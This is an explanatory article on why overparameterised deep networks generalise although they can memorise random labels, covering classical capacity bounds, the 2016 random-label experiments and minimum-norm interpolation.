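# Why deep networks generalise when they could memorise their training data

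## What are memorisation and generalisation, and what did classical theory predict?

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data not used in its training. Memorisation is fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen that example, rather than on a pattern it shares with others. Deep neural networks, which underlie most current systems for recognising images and generating text, can do both. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image-recognition networks can fit their training set even when the labels are random, so that there is no pattern to learn. The same networks, trained with the true labels, do well on new pictures. The statistical theory of the time gave little reason to expect this, and anyone following the textbook rules of thumb would not have built such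 networks.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line $y = ax + b$ has two, $a$ and $b$. A neural network has many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them. Even a network that is small by current standards can have more than a million parameters.

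Training starts from a set of labelled examples, say photographs with the name of the object in each. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the labels. For deep networks this is nearly always some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It picks one example or a small batch at random, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on that batch fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats, usually over many passes through the data. For a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$, and with half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, one step is

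$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(wx - y)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take $w = 1$, $x = 2$, $y = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The prediction is 2, which is 3 too low; the step raises $w$ to 1.6 and the prediction to 3.2. A deep network needs more arithmetic to find the direction, but the step is of the same kind.

The training error $\hat R$ is the average error on the training examples. The expected error $R$ on new examples from the same source is what matters when the model is used. Practitioners estimate it with the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is $R - \hat R$. A model that mislabels 1% of its training pictures and 9% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

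A table that stores the answers to 1,000 of the million possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 makes no mistakes on those thousand but has no answer to the other 999,000. The rule of column addition gets all million right. Both have a training error of zero on the thousand, so we cannot tell them apart by their training error. Overfitting is a milder and more common form of the table's failure, in which a model matches accidents of its training sample so closely that it predicts worse on new data than a model with a looser fit would. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) gives the example of a dog that has learned to sit only when it hears its owner's exact pronunciation of "sit".

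A model that stores its training data can still generalise. The nearest-neighbour method keeps the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example, and on many problems it predicts quite well. Generalisation therefore depends a good deal on how a model handles inputs that fall between its stored examples. Wrong labels are a clearer case of memorisation. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "lorry", no pattern in the other photographs supports that label, and a model can fit it only by treating that picture as an exception.

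Practitioners discourage overfitting with several techniques, known together as regularisation. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training error proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours smaller weights. Dropout sets randomly selected outputs of a layer to zero at each training step, which stops the network from depending on any single unit. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as pictures with a different crop or brightness, and keeps their labels. Early stopping halts training once the error on a separate validation set stops falling, even if the training error would fall further. The first three are explicit regularisation. Early stopping is a borderline case because people apply it on purpose but it adds no penalty, and Zhang and colleagues class it as implicit.

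### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The usual explanation of overfitting starts from an identity about squared error. Suppose that the label at some input is $y = g + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true average value there and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A learning method with training set $D$ predicts $f_D$. A different training set of the same size would have led to a different prediction; let $\bar f$ be the average over all of them. Then

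$$y - f_D = (y - g) + (g - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_D).$$

Square both sides and average over the noise and over the training sets. The cross terms vanish, because the noise averages to zero independently of the training set and because $\bar f - f_D$ averages to zero by the definition of $\bar f$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_D)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\bar f - g)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D - \bar f)^2\big].$$

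The first term is noise that no method can remove. The second is the squared bias, where bias is the error of the average prediction. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

Say that three training sets lead to predictions of 4, 6 and 8 where the truth is 5. The average prediction is 6, so the bias is 1 and the squared bias is 1. The predictions miss their own average by 2, 0 and 2, which gives a variance of $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 \approx 2.67$. They miss the truth by 1, 1 and 3, which gives a mean squared error of $(1 + 1 + 9)/3 \approx 3.67$, and that is indeed 1 + 2.67. (Noise in the labels would come on top.)

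Suppose a second method moves each of these predictions halfway towards a poor fixed guess of 7. The predictions become 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The squared bias rises to 2.25, but the variance drops to 0.67, so the total error falls from 3.67 to 2.92. The classical case for regularisation is that adding bias can reduce a method's total error if it makes the method less sensitive to random variation in its training sample.

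The U-shaped curve comes from applying the same reasoning to the size of a model. A model with few parameters can represent few functions, probably none of them close to the true one, so its bias is high. Its variance is low because it gives much the same answer whatever the sample. Adding parameters lowers the bias and raises the variance. At first the bias falls by more than the variance rises, so test error goes down. Later, little bias remains and the variance keeps rising, so test error goes up again, which makes a model of intermediate size the best.

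For some methods this is what happens. The variance of a prediction that averages the $k$ nearest neighbours is proportional to $1/k$, so averaging over more neighbours reduces it but also blurs real detail. In ordinary linear regression with fixed inputs, the variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Neal notes that this regression result holds only when a matrix built from the data is invertible, which is impossible once there are more parameters than examples. The identity itself doesn't imply a tradeoff. It splits the error into parts, and the algebra allows bias and variance to fall together, so we have to measure whether variance rises as a given kind of model grows.

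### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on neural networks

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this analysis to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), which became the standard reference. They summarised the dilemma as "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

They measured both quantities directly by training the same method on many separate samples and comparing the results. One task was to classify points as above or below a wavy line, given 100 examples. When the line determined every label, a network with 15 hidden units did best. When they made the labels near the line partly random, a single hidden unit was best. Nearest-neighbour averaging showed the same pattern, with two or three neighbours best for the clean task and eight or nine for the noisy one. These results fit the U-shaped picture well.

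The results on handwritten digits were less clear. Each training set held 200 images of 16 by 16 pixels, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random to make the task harder. A network with only four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 training steps. Its test error then rose while its training error kept falling, which is a textbook case of overfitting. But when Geman and his co-authors varied the number of hidden units, the variance dipped in the largest networks instead of continuing to rise. They attributed this to incomplete convergence and to having stopped training each network at its best point, and they maintained their general claim.

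Neal argues that these plots never supported the claim for neural networks, because variance in the digit experiment falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of network sizes. The criticism seems fair, although early stopping itself limits variance, which makes the plot hard to interpret either way. The networks' size relative to their data also matters. The largest had 24 hidden units and, counting its connections, about 6,400 weights for 200 training images. Later measurements on much wider networks also found that variance falls with width.

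Geman and colleagues argued that a network general enough to learn anything would need far too many examples to bring its variance down, and that for hard perceptual tasks a large enough training set "exists only in theory". They judged the networks of their day largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception, and did not expect faster hardware to help, because they thought the problem was too little data. They proposed building the right biases in by hand. When they gave a nearest-neighbour classifier a similarity measure that ignored shifts and tolerated small distortions of a digit, its errors fell markedly.

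The paper also notes that when a polynomial's degree exceeds the number of data points, many different polynomials fit the data, and the one a method finds may depend critically on the algorithm and its starting point. The paper treats this dependence as a source of variance, but it could equally lead to good predictions if the algorithm happened to favour the right polynomial, which suggests a way out of the dilemma.

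### Capacity, and why the bounds go silent

Statistical learning theory instead gives an upper bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is.

Take one fixed rule, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Its error rate on $m$ random examples will be close to its true error rate, typically within about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Training, however, picks the best-looking rule out of a great many, and some rules look good by luck. One person who calls ten coin flips correctly is remarkable; among a thousand people who try, the odds are better than even that somebody will. For a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, the allowance for luck works out as follows. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every rule in $H$ satisfies

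$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\log |H| + \log (2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, but for a network even the logarithm can be large. A network with $p$ parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32p}$ functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about $22p$. The square root therefore exceeds 1 once the network has more than about one parameter for every eleven examples.

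With real-valued parameters $H$ is infinite, and the theory needs another measure of capacity. The commonest is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension: the size of the largest set of points to which the model can give every possible pattern of two labels. If $\Delta_H(m)$ is the greatest number of different labellings that the model can produce on $m$ points, then

$$\mathrm{VCdim}(H) = \max\{m : \Delta_H(m) = 2^m\}.$$

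Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points into two classes in all eight possible ways, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the model can match coin flips on the actual inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

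where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $h$ also outputs $+1$ or $-1$. A single fixed rule scores 0. A model that can fit every random labelling scores 1.

Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm $A$ instead of the set of functions. It asks how much the loss $\ell$ on any example $z$ can change when someone replaces one training example. The algorithm is $\beta$-stable if

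$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \beta$$

for every $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$. Classification by the single nearest neighbour does as badly as possible here, because swapping one stored label can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A neural network's VC dimension grows with its size. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved that a network of $N$ on-off units with $W$ weights has a VC dimension below $2W\log_2(eN)$, which is roughly the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, they concluded that an error rate of $\epsilon$ requires about $W/\epsilon$ examples, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy, a rule of thumb engineers already used. A simpler rule is that a model should not have more parameters than data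 points. In *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, Baldi traces this rule to long experience with linear and logistic regression.

The standard VC guarantee, which Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, sets out for comparison with his own, is

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{c}{m}\Big(d \log\frac{m}{d} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)},$$

with $d$ the VC dimension and $c$ a constant. Without the constant and the logarithms, the added term is about $\sqrt{d/m}$. Given 100,000 examples, a capacity of 1,000 makes it 0.1, which is informative. A capacity of 10,000 makes it 0.32. At a capacity of 100,000 it reaches 1, and the guarantee then says that the error rate is at most 100%, which was never in doubt. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 images. With the parameter count standing in for capacity, the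 added term is about 5.7.

The classical upper bounds on error did not guarantee that large networks would generalise, but they left open the possibility. Baum and Haussler also proved that training on too few examples leads to failure, but only for *some* distributions of data, which photographs or sentences need not resemble. The pessimism about large networks came from treating the bounds as roughly tight in practice. On that reading, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, no network with even 100,000 parameters should have been any use outside its training data. By the middle of the 2010s, the best image classifiers available were networks with tens of millions of parameters.

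### Early dissent

Some researchers had noticed the mismatch long before. In a 1995 essay on refereeing papers for the NIPS conference, the statistician Leo Breiman listed questions that neural network theorists had not answered. He asked why networks with so many parameters do not overfit and what their effective number of parameters is.

Peter Bartlett offered a partial answer. Networks often worked with far fewer training examples than weights, he noted, so the number of weights was probably the wrong thing to count. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $A$. With $n$ inputs and $m$ training examples, and ignoring some logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong classification is at most an error estimate from the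 training set plus

$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}.$$

The number of hidden units does not appear in Bartlett's bound, so a network can be any width as long as the total weight into each unit stays small. Part of the intuition is that the units have an S-shaped response, which is almost straight near zero. Small weights keep them in that range, where the network behaves much like a linear model, however many units it has. The error estimate is also stricter than a plain count of mistakes, because a training example counts as correct only if the output is on the right side by a clear margin.

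This gave a justification for weight decay and early stopping, which both tend to keep weights small, but it did not settle Breiman's question. Doubling the permitted weight $A$ multiplies the bound's added term by eight, and it takes 64 times as many examples to make up for that. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound also does not carry over to most modern networks, because units in these networks pass on any positive sum unchanged instead of levelling off. Finally, Bartlett's result applies if training finds a network with small weights that also fits the data, but it does not explain why training should find one when so many other settings of the weights would fit the data equally well.

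## What did the random-label experiments of 2016 show?

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, ran experiments on the question that Bartlett had left open. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with increasing numbers of hidden units. They trained to convergence without weight decay or dropout. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although on the classical account the extra units could only add variance, because they could not improve the fit. The generalisation gap did not grow even in networks with more parameters than training examples.

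To rule out the possibility that larger networks did better only because they could come closer to the true function, Neyshabur and colleagues relabelled all the data to match the predictions of a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. A network of that size could then represent the truth exactly, but larger ones still did better on new data. They also gave 5% of the examples random labels, to see whether large networks would fit the noise and do worse on new data, and found no significant overfitting. They suspected that the optimiser was leading training towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with a small norm, because most of the weight settings that fit the data perfectly "would horribly overfit", but they did not know the right measure of complexity. Two years later Zhang and colleagues, who credit this work with raising the question, increased the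 share of random labels to as much as 100%.

### The design

Zhang and colleagues adapted the randomisation test from statistics. They trained a network on real data, then trained the same architecture with the same optimiser and settings on a copy of the data whose labels were unrelated to the images. Anything in the architecture or training procedure that was supposed to keep the generalisation gap small was therefore still present in the second run.

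Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and lorries. Besides the original data, Zhang and colleagues prepared five altered versions:

- partly corrupted labels, where each label has a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random class;
- random labels throughout;
- shuffled pixels, with one fixed rearrangement applied to every picture, in training and test sets alike;
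- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each picture;
- Gaussian noise in place of the pictures, with the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

The random labels stay fixed during training, so each picture has the same label on every pass. They are drawn from all ten classes, so about a tenth are correct by chance. If the correct class were excluded, the labels would carry information, because each would rule out one class for its picture. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that a network trained on labels that were always wrong had a test accuracy below chance, because it had learned from this information.

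Zhang and colleagues tested scaled-down versions of two well-known convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which suits it to photographs. The researchers also tested two plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For the main comparison, they switched off weight decay and data augmentation.

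### The results on CIFAR-10

All the networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The other results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
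| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs within a batch, mainly to make training more stable.)

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so Inception's generalisation gap was about 90 percentage points on the random labels, compared with about 14 on the true ones, although only the labels had changed. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) take the lesson to be that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

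Fitting the random labels was also easy. Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the learning rate schedule, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted shuffled pixels and pure noise, so the convolutional design, although well suited to photographs, did not prevent them from memorising images with no structure. One inference is that whatever makes these networks easy to train can't be what makes them generalise, since training went smoothly with both true and random labels.

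The larger of the two MLPs has more parameters than Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, but it classifies only 52% of the test pictures correctly, compared with Inception's 86%. The MLP still does far better than guessing, but its test accuracy is 48 points below its training accuracy. An explanation of why networks generalise should also account for the difference in test accuracy between the two networks, which neither training error nor parameter count predicts.

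The networks fitted their training sets perfectly at every level of label corruption. Test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks evidently learned the remaining signal while also memorising the noise.

Memorising wrong labels did harm predictions on new inputs, and a later experiment showed which ones. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures either "animal" or "object", then switched 30% of the cats to "object", which changed only 3% of all labels. After training to zero error, the network classified roughly 30% of the *test* cats as objects and other animals much as before, even though the labels had never identified which animals were cats.

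### ImageNet and the role of regularisation

ImageNet is a much larger test, with 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained the full-sized Inception V3 network on it with different regularisers switched on. The accuracies here are top-1, meaning that only the network's first guess counts.

| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
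|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| true | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| true | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| true | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the task. With both weight decay and dropout, it still fitted 91.18%.

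On the true labels, removing every regulariser lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 59.80%. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is still vastly better than the 0.1% of random guessing, and conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalisation, meaning that networks can generalise without it and can memorise with it. That seems right, but regularisation still matters in practice, since removing it nearly doubled the error rate, from 22% to 40%. Most of the benefit came from data augmentation, which on its own recovered 13 of the 18 points. Unlike the other two techniques, augmentation supplies information, such as the fact that a dog in a slightly different crop is still a dog.

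The experiments also showed some conventional overfitting. Without regularisers, test accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 63.16% during training and then fell to 59.80%, so stopping early would have helped. Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit on CIFAR-10, where removing both weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy by only about 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with regularisers on. Inception still reached 100% training accuracy with weight decay, and over 99% with data augmentation after longer training. The exception was AlexNet, which they report "failed to converge" on random labels with its default weight decay. A defender of the classical view could cite this as a case where a routine penalty did prevent memorisation during training. But the same penalty raised AlexNet's test accuracy on true labels by little more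 than a percentage point, and Inception generalised better without any comparable restriction.

### Why a modest network can fit any labels

The experiments cover only a handful of architectures, so Zhang and colleagues added a theorem to show that fitting arbitrary labels doesn't require a special one. They proved that a network with one hidden layer (two layers, counting the output layer, as they do) and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. Each CIFAR-10 picture, as cropped for the experiments, consists of $28 \times 28 \times 3 = 2{,}352$ numbers, so 102,352 weights would be enough to fit any labelling of all 50,000 pictures, and Inception has 16 times as many.

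The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(s, 0)$ when their weighted sum is $s$. For an input $z$, the network computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\, 0),$$

where $\langle a, z\rangle$ is the sum of the input's $d$ numbers weighted by the $d$ entries of $a$. All $n$ units share the same $a$, and each has its own threshold $b_j$ and output weight $w_j$. That makes $d + n + n$ weights.

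Let the training points be $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. First choose $a$ so that the numbers $x_i = \langle a, z_i\rangle$ are all different. Almost any $a$ will do, because two distinct points get the same number only if $a$ happens to be perpendicular to the line between them. Renumber the points so that the $x_i$ increase, and place one threshold just below each:

$$b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n.$$

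The output of unit $j$ on point $i$ is now $A_{ij} = \max(x_i - b_j, 0)$. If $j > i$, the threshold $b_j$ lies above $x_i$ and the entry is zero, so the matrix $A$ has only zeros above its diagonal. On the diagonal the entries are $x_i - b_i$, which are positive. A triangular matrix with no zero on its diagonal is invertible, so the equation $Aw = y$ has a solution $w$ for every $y$, and with those output weights the network fits every label. ∎

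The construction in effect fits the points one at a time. Unit 1 alone determines the output on the first point. Unit 2 outputs zero on the first point, so its weight can correct the output on the second without changing the first. Each later unit corrects the next point in the same way.

Take three points with $x = 1, 2, 3$, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0, 1. The equations are

$$0.5w_1 = 1, \qquad 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0, \qquad 2.5w_1 + 1.5w_2 + 0.5w_3 = 1,$$

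with the solution $w = (2, -6, 10)$. The fit is exact, but halfway between the points the output is 2 and then $-2$, although every label is 0 or 1. A network built in this way would be a poor predictor.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments test whether SGD can find them. Networks can also memorise with fewer than $2n + d$ parameters. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) describes later results in which a deep, narrow network memorises $N$ well-separated points with a number of parameters of order $d + \sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such savings depend on having a fixed number of classes. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives a construction that stores each label as a short binary string, which the network extracts bit by bit, and notes that this does not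 carry over directly to labels that can be any real number.

### What the experiments rule out

The argument against the older explanations applies to any theory that bounds the generalisation gap by a number $B$ that depends on the architecture, the training algorithm, the images and how many there are, but not on the labels. $B$ is then the same for the true and the random labels. Inception's gap on random labels was 0.90, so if the theory is correct, $B$ is at least 0.90. The theory therefore cannot guarantee a test error below 90% on the true labels, where the measured error was 14%.

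The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are both numbers of this kind. The experiment nearly measures Rademacher complexity directly, and the result is about 1, the maximum. The definition uses two classes and averages over every random labelling, whereas Zhang and colleagues used ten classes and drew only a few labellings. The small number of draws hardly matters with 50,000 pictures, because changing one label can move the best achievable score by at most 2/50,000, so the score barely varies between draws. Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that ReLU networks with $W$ weights in $L$ layers can have a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$. For a network with Inception's 1.65 million weights, that would be far more than the number of pictures.

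These measures would still fail to explain generalisation if they counted only the functions SGD can reach, instead of every function the architecture could represent. Zhang and colleagues call the size of that reachable set the *effective* capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would be close to true error on any data. With random labels the true error is 90% for every function, so training error would have stayed near 90% too, but SGD brought it to zero.

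Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm, not of a set of functions, but it has the same weakness because it must hold on *all* training sets, including those with random labels. A $\beta$-stable algorithm has an expected generalisation gap of at most $\beta$, so an algorithm that produces a gap of 0.90 on random labels cannot be $\beta$-stable for any $\beta$ below 0.90.

This was awkward for a result that two of the paper's authors had published only a year before. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, had proved that SGD is uniformly stable if it does not run for too long. They compared two runs on training sets that differ in one example. The runs stay identical until SGD first picks that example, and after that the difference between them grows by a limited amount per step. When the loss is convex and smooth, with gradients no longer than $L$,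 and the step sizes $\alpha_t$ are small enough, $T$ steps on $n$ examples give

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the proof requires step sizes that shrink during training and allows only a few passes over the data. The theorem is still true, but it gives no useful bound for networks trained long enough to memorise random labels. The same training schedule produces networks that generalise when the labels are true.

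These results don't contradict the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems give no guarantee that a complex class of functions will do well, but they don't rule it out. The experiments are also compatible with any explanation that depends on the labels. For example, SGD may reach very complicated functions when the labels are random and only simple ones when they are real. If so, a bound that uses some property of the network after training, such as its weights or the margins of its predictions, can take different values in the two cases. Some theorists reply that older bounds of this sort already do. Zhang and colleagues wrote that "we have yet to discover a precise formal measure" by which such networks are simple, and they suggested looking to SGD, based on an analysis of linear models.

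### A test for explanations

When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they asked anyone who proposes a measure of generalisation to compute it for a network trained on real labels and for one trained on random labels. If the two values are the same, the measure cannot explain generalisation, because it does not distinguish a network that generalises from one that cannot.

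A network has the same number of parameters whether it is trained on true or random labels, but some other quantities differ. For example, the effective rank of a layer's weight matrix is roughly the number of independent directions the layer substantially uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label experiment with three kinds of network and finds that the inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones.

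A measure that separates real labels from random ones may still be useless for comparing two ordinary datasets or two decent networks, because real and random labels are opposite extremes. *Position* (2025), a critique of many proposed measures, gives the example of one that takes nearly identical values on datasets of different difficulty.

### What a memorising network has learned

Later work has blurred the distinction between networks that learn and networks that memorise. Random labels have no link to the pictures, but the pictures still have edges and textures, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that networks pick up some of this structure. Training first on random labels can even help a network learn a real task afterwards, although under some conditions it hurts, because the later layers have become too specialised.

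Conversely, networks trained only on true labels retain a lot of information about individual examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes an image network trained on ImageNet's correct labels, assigns each training picture a random label as well, and trains a single extra layer to predict that label from the network's internal features. The layer predicts about 70% of the random labels correctly. It fails when given the features of an untrained network, so the information that distinguishes each picture must have entered the features during training.

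How a memorising network treats pictures it has never seen is a separate matter. It might work like the nearest-neighbour method. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, a study from October 2026, tested a consequence of this idea: if every network used the same notion of similarity, networks that had memorised the same labels would agree on new pictures. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a single fixed set of random labels, varying only the random starting weights. To measure disagreement they used

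$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the list of class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one network is certain of "cat" and another of "lorry", the average is an even split with an entropy of one bit, each network alone has an entropy of zero, and the disagreement is one bit. If both are equally torn between the two classes, it is zero.

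The 20 networks came to agree almost completely on the training pictures. On test pictures, they grew more confident as training went on but disagreed more, whereas networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. In a further check, the labels predicted for a test picture were spread evenly over the classes as the starting weights varied. So the training labels do not determine what a memorising network predicts for other pictures, and the networks cannot all be following the same nearest-match rule.

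Networks may use a slight inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels, although Attri and Guth suggest that they use none. On real pictures, the networks disagreed somewhat less than 20 independent guessers would, whereas on random-pixel images their disagreement came close to that level. The shortfall on real pictures could reflect a weak common tendency or just uneven confidence, since the comparison assumes that all the guessers are equally sure.

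They also measured how memorisation scales, using between 3,125 and 50,000 training pictures and networks of eight widths. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of pictures, so that twice as many pictures called for a network about a third wider. The training time was more surprising. If a network stored each example separately, the number of times it had to see an example should not depend on how many others there were. In fact it fell as the dataset grew. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ examples was close to

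$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $a$ was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, while $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels, this gives about 59 passes with 3,125 pictures and 36 with 50,000.

Attri and Guth take this as a sign that unrelated examples somehow help one another, by a mechanism they have not identified. The decline may instead come from the time that training takes to get started. Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of times the network sees any example, $an + b$, where $a$ is a fixed number of viewings per example and $b$ is a one-off total of around 75,000. At their batch size, $b$ is about 700 updates, and it hardly depends on whether there is anything to learn, so it could be a start-up phase. The decline also appeared for random labels when they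 increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, but larger steps might shorten a start-up phase too. They ran each combination of settings only once, and they offer the formula as a description of their measurements, not as a general law.

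## How can a model fit every training point, noise included, and still predict well?

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which this happens, and we can work out nearly everything about it exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, called features, and the model predicts $\langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of the features weighted by $p$ parameters $w$. When the number of training examples $n$ is less than $p$, fitting them exactly means solving $n$ equations in $p$ unknowns. Unless some inputs are linear combinations of others, infinitely many $w$ do this for any labels, even random ones. How well the model predicts depends on which of these solutions training finds.

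### The solution that gradient descent finds

One step of SGD on example $i$ is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(\langle w, x_i\rangle - y_i)\,x_i,$$

which adds some multiple of $x_i$ to the weights. If training starts at $w = 0$, then after any number of steps $w$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. In matrix form $w = X^\top\alpha$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\alpha$ holds one coefficient per example. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this settles the matter once training fits every label. Putting $w = X^\top\alpha$ into $Xw = y$ gives $XX^\top\alpha = y$, which has exactly one solution, so

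$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

This $w$ is the minimum-norm solution. Any other exact solution can be written as $w + v$, with $v \neq 0$. Both fit the data, so $Xv = 0$, which means that $v$ is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to $w$, a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras, $\lVert w + v\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$, which is larger than $\lVert w\rVert^2$.

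The smallest case has one example, $x = (2, 1)$ with $y = 5$. Every $w$ with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fits it, including $(2.5, 0)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$. If training starts from zero, each step moves the weights along the direction $(2, 1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ they go to $(1, 0.5)$, then $(1.5, 0.75)$, halving the error each time, and converge to $(2, 1)$. This solution has a squared norm of 5, compared with 6.25, 10 and 25 for the other three, even though training included no penalty on large weights. The result depends on the starting point, though. Training that began at $(1, 3)$ would stay there, because the error is already zero.

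The equation $XX^\top\alpha = y$ uses the inputs only through their dot products, so we can replace those with a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of two inputs after transforming them into a much larger set of features. Fitting the data exactly then means solving one linear system with $n$ unknowns. Zhang and colleagues solved it for MNIST in under three minutes and got a test error of 1.2%, without preprocessing or regularisation. When they passed the images through a standard set of edge-detecting filters (Gabor wavelets) before fitting, the error fell to 0.6%. Adding regularisation improved neither result.

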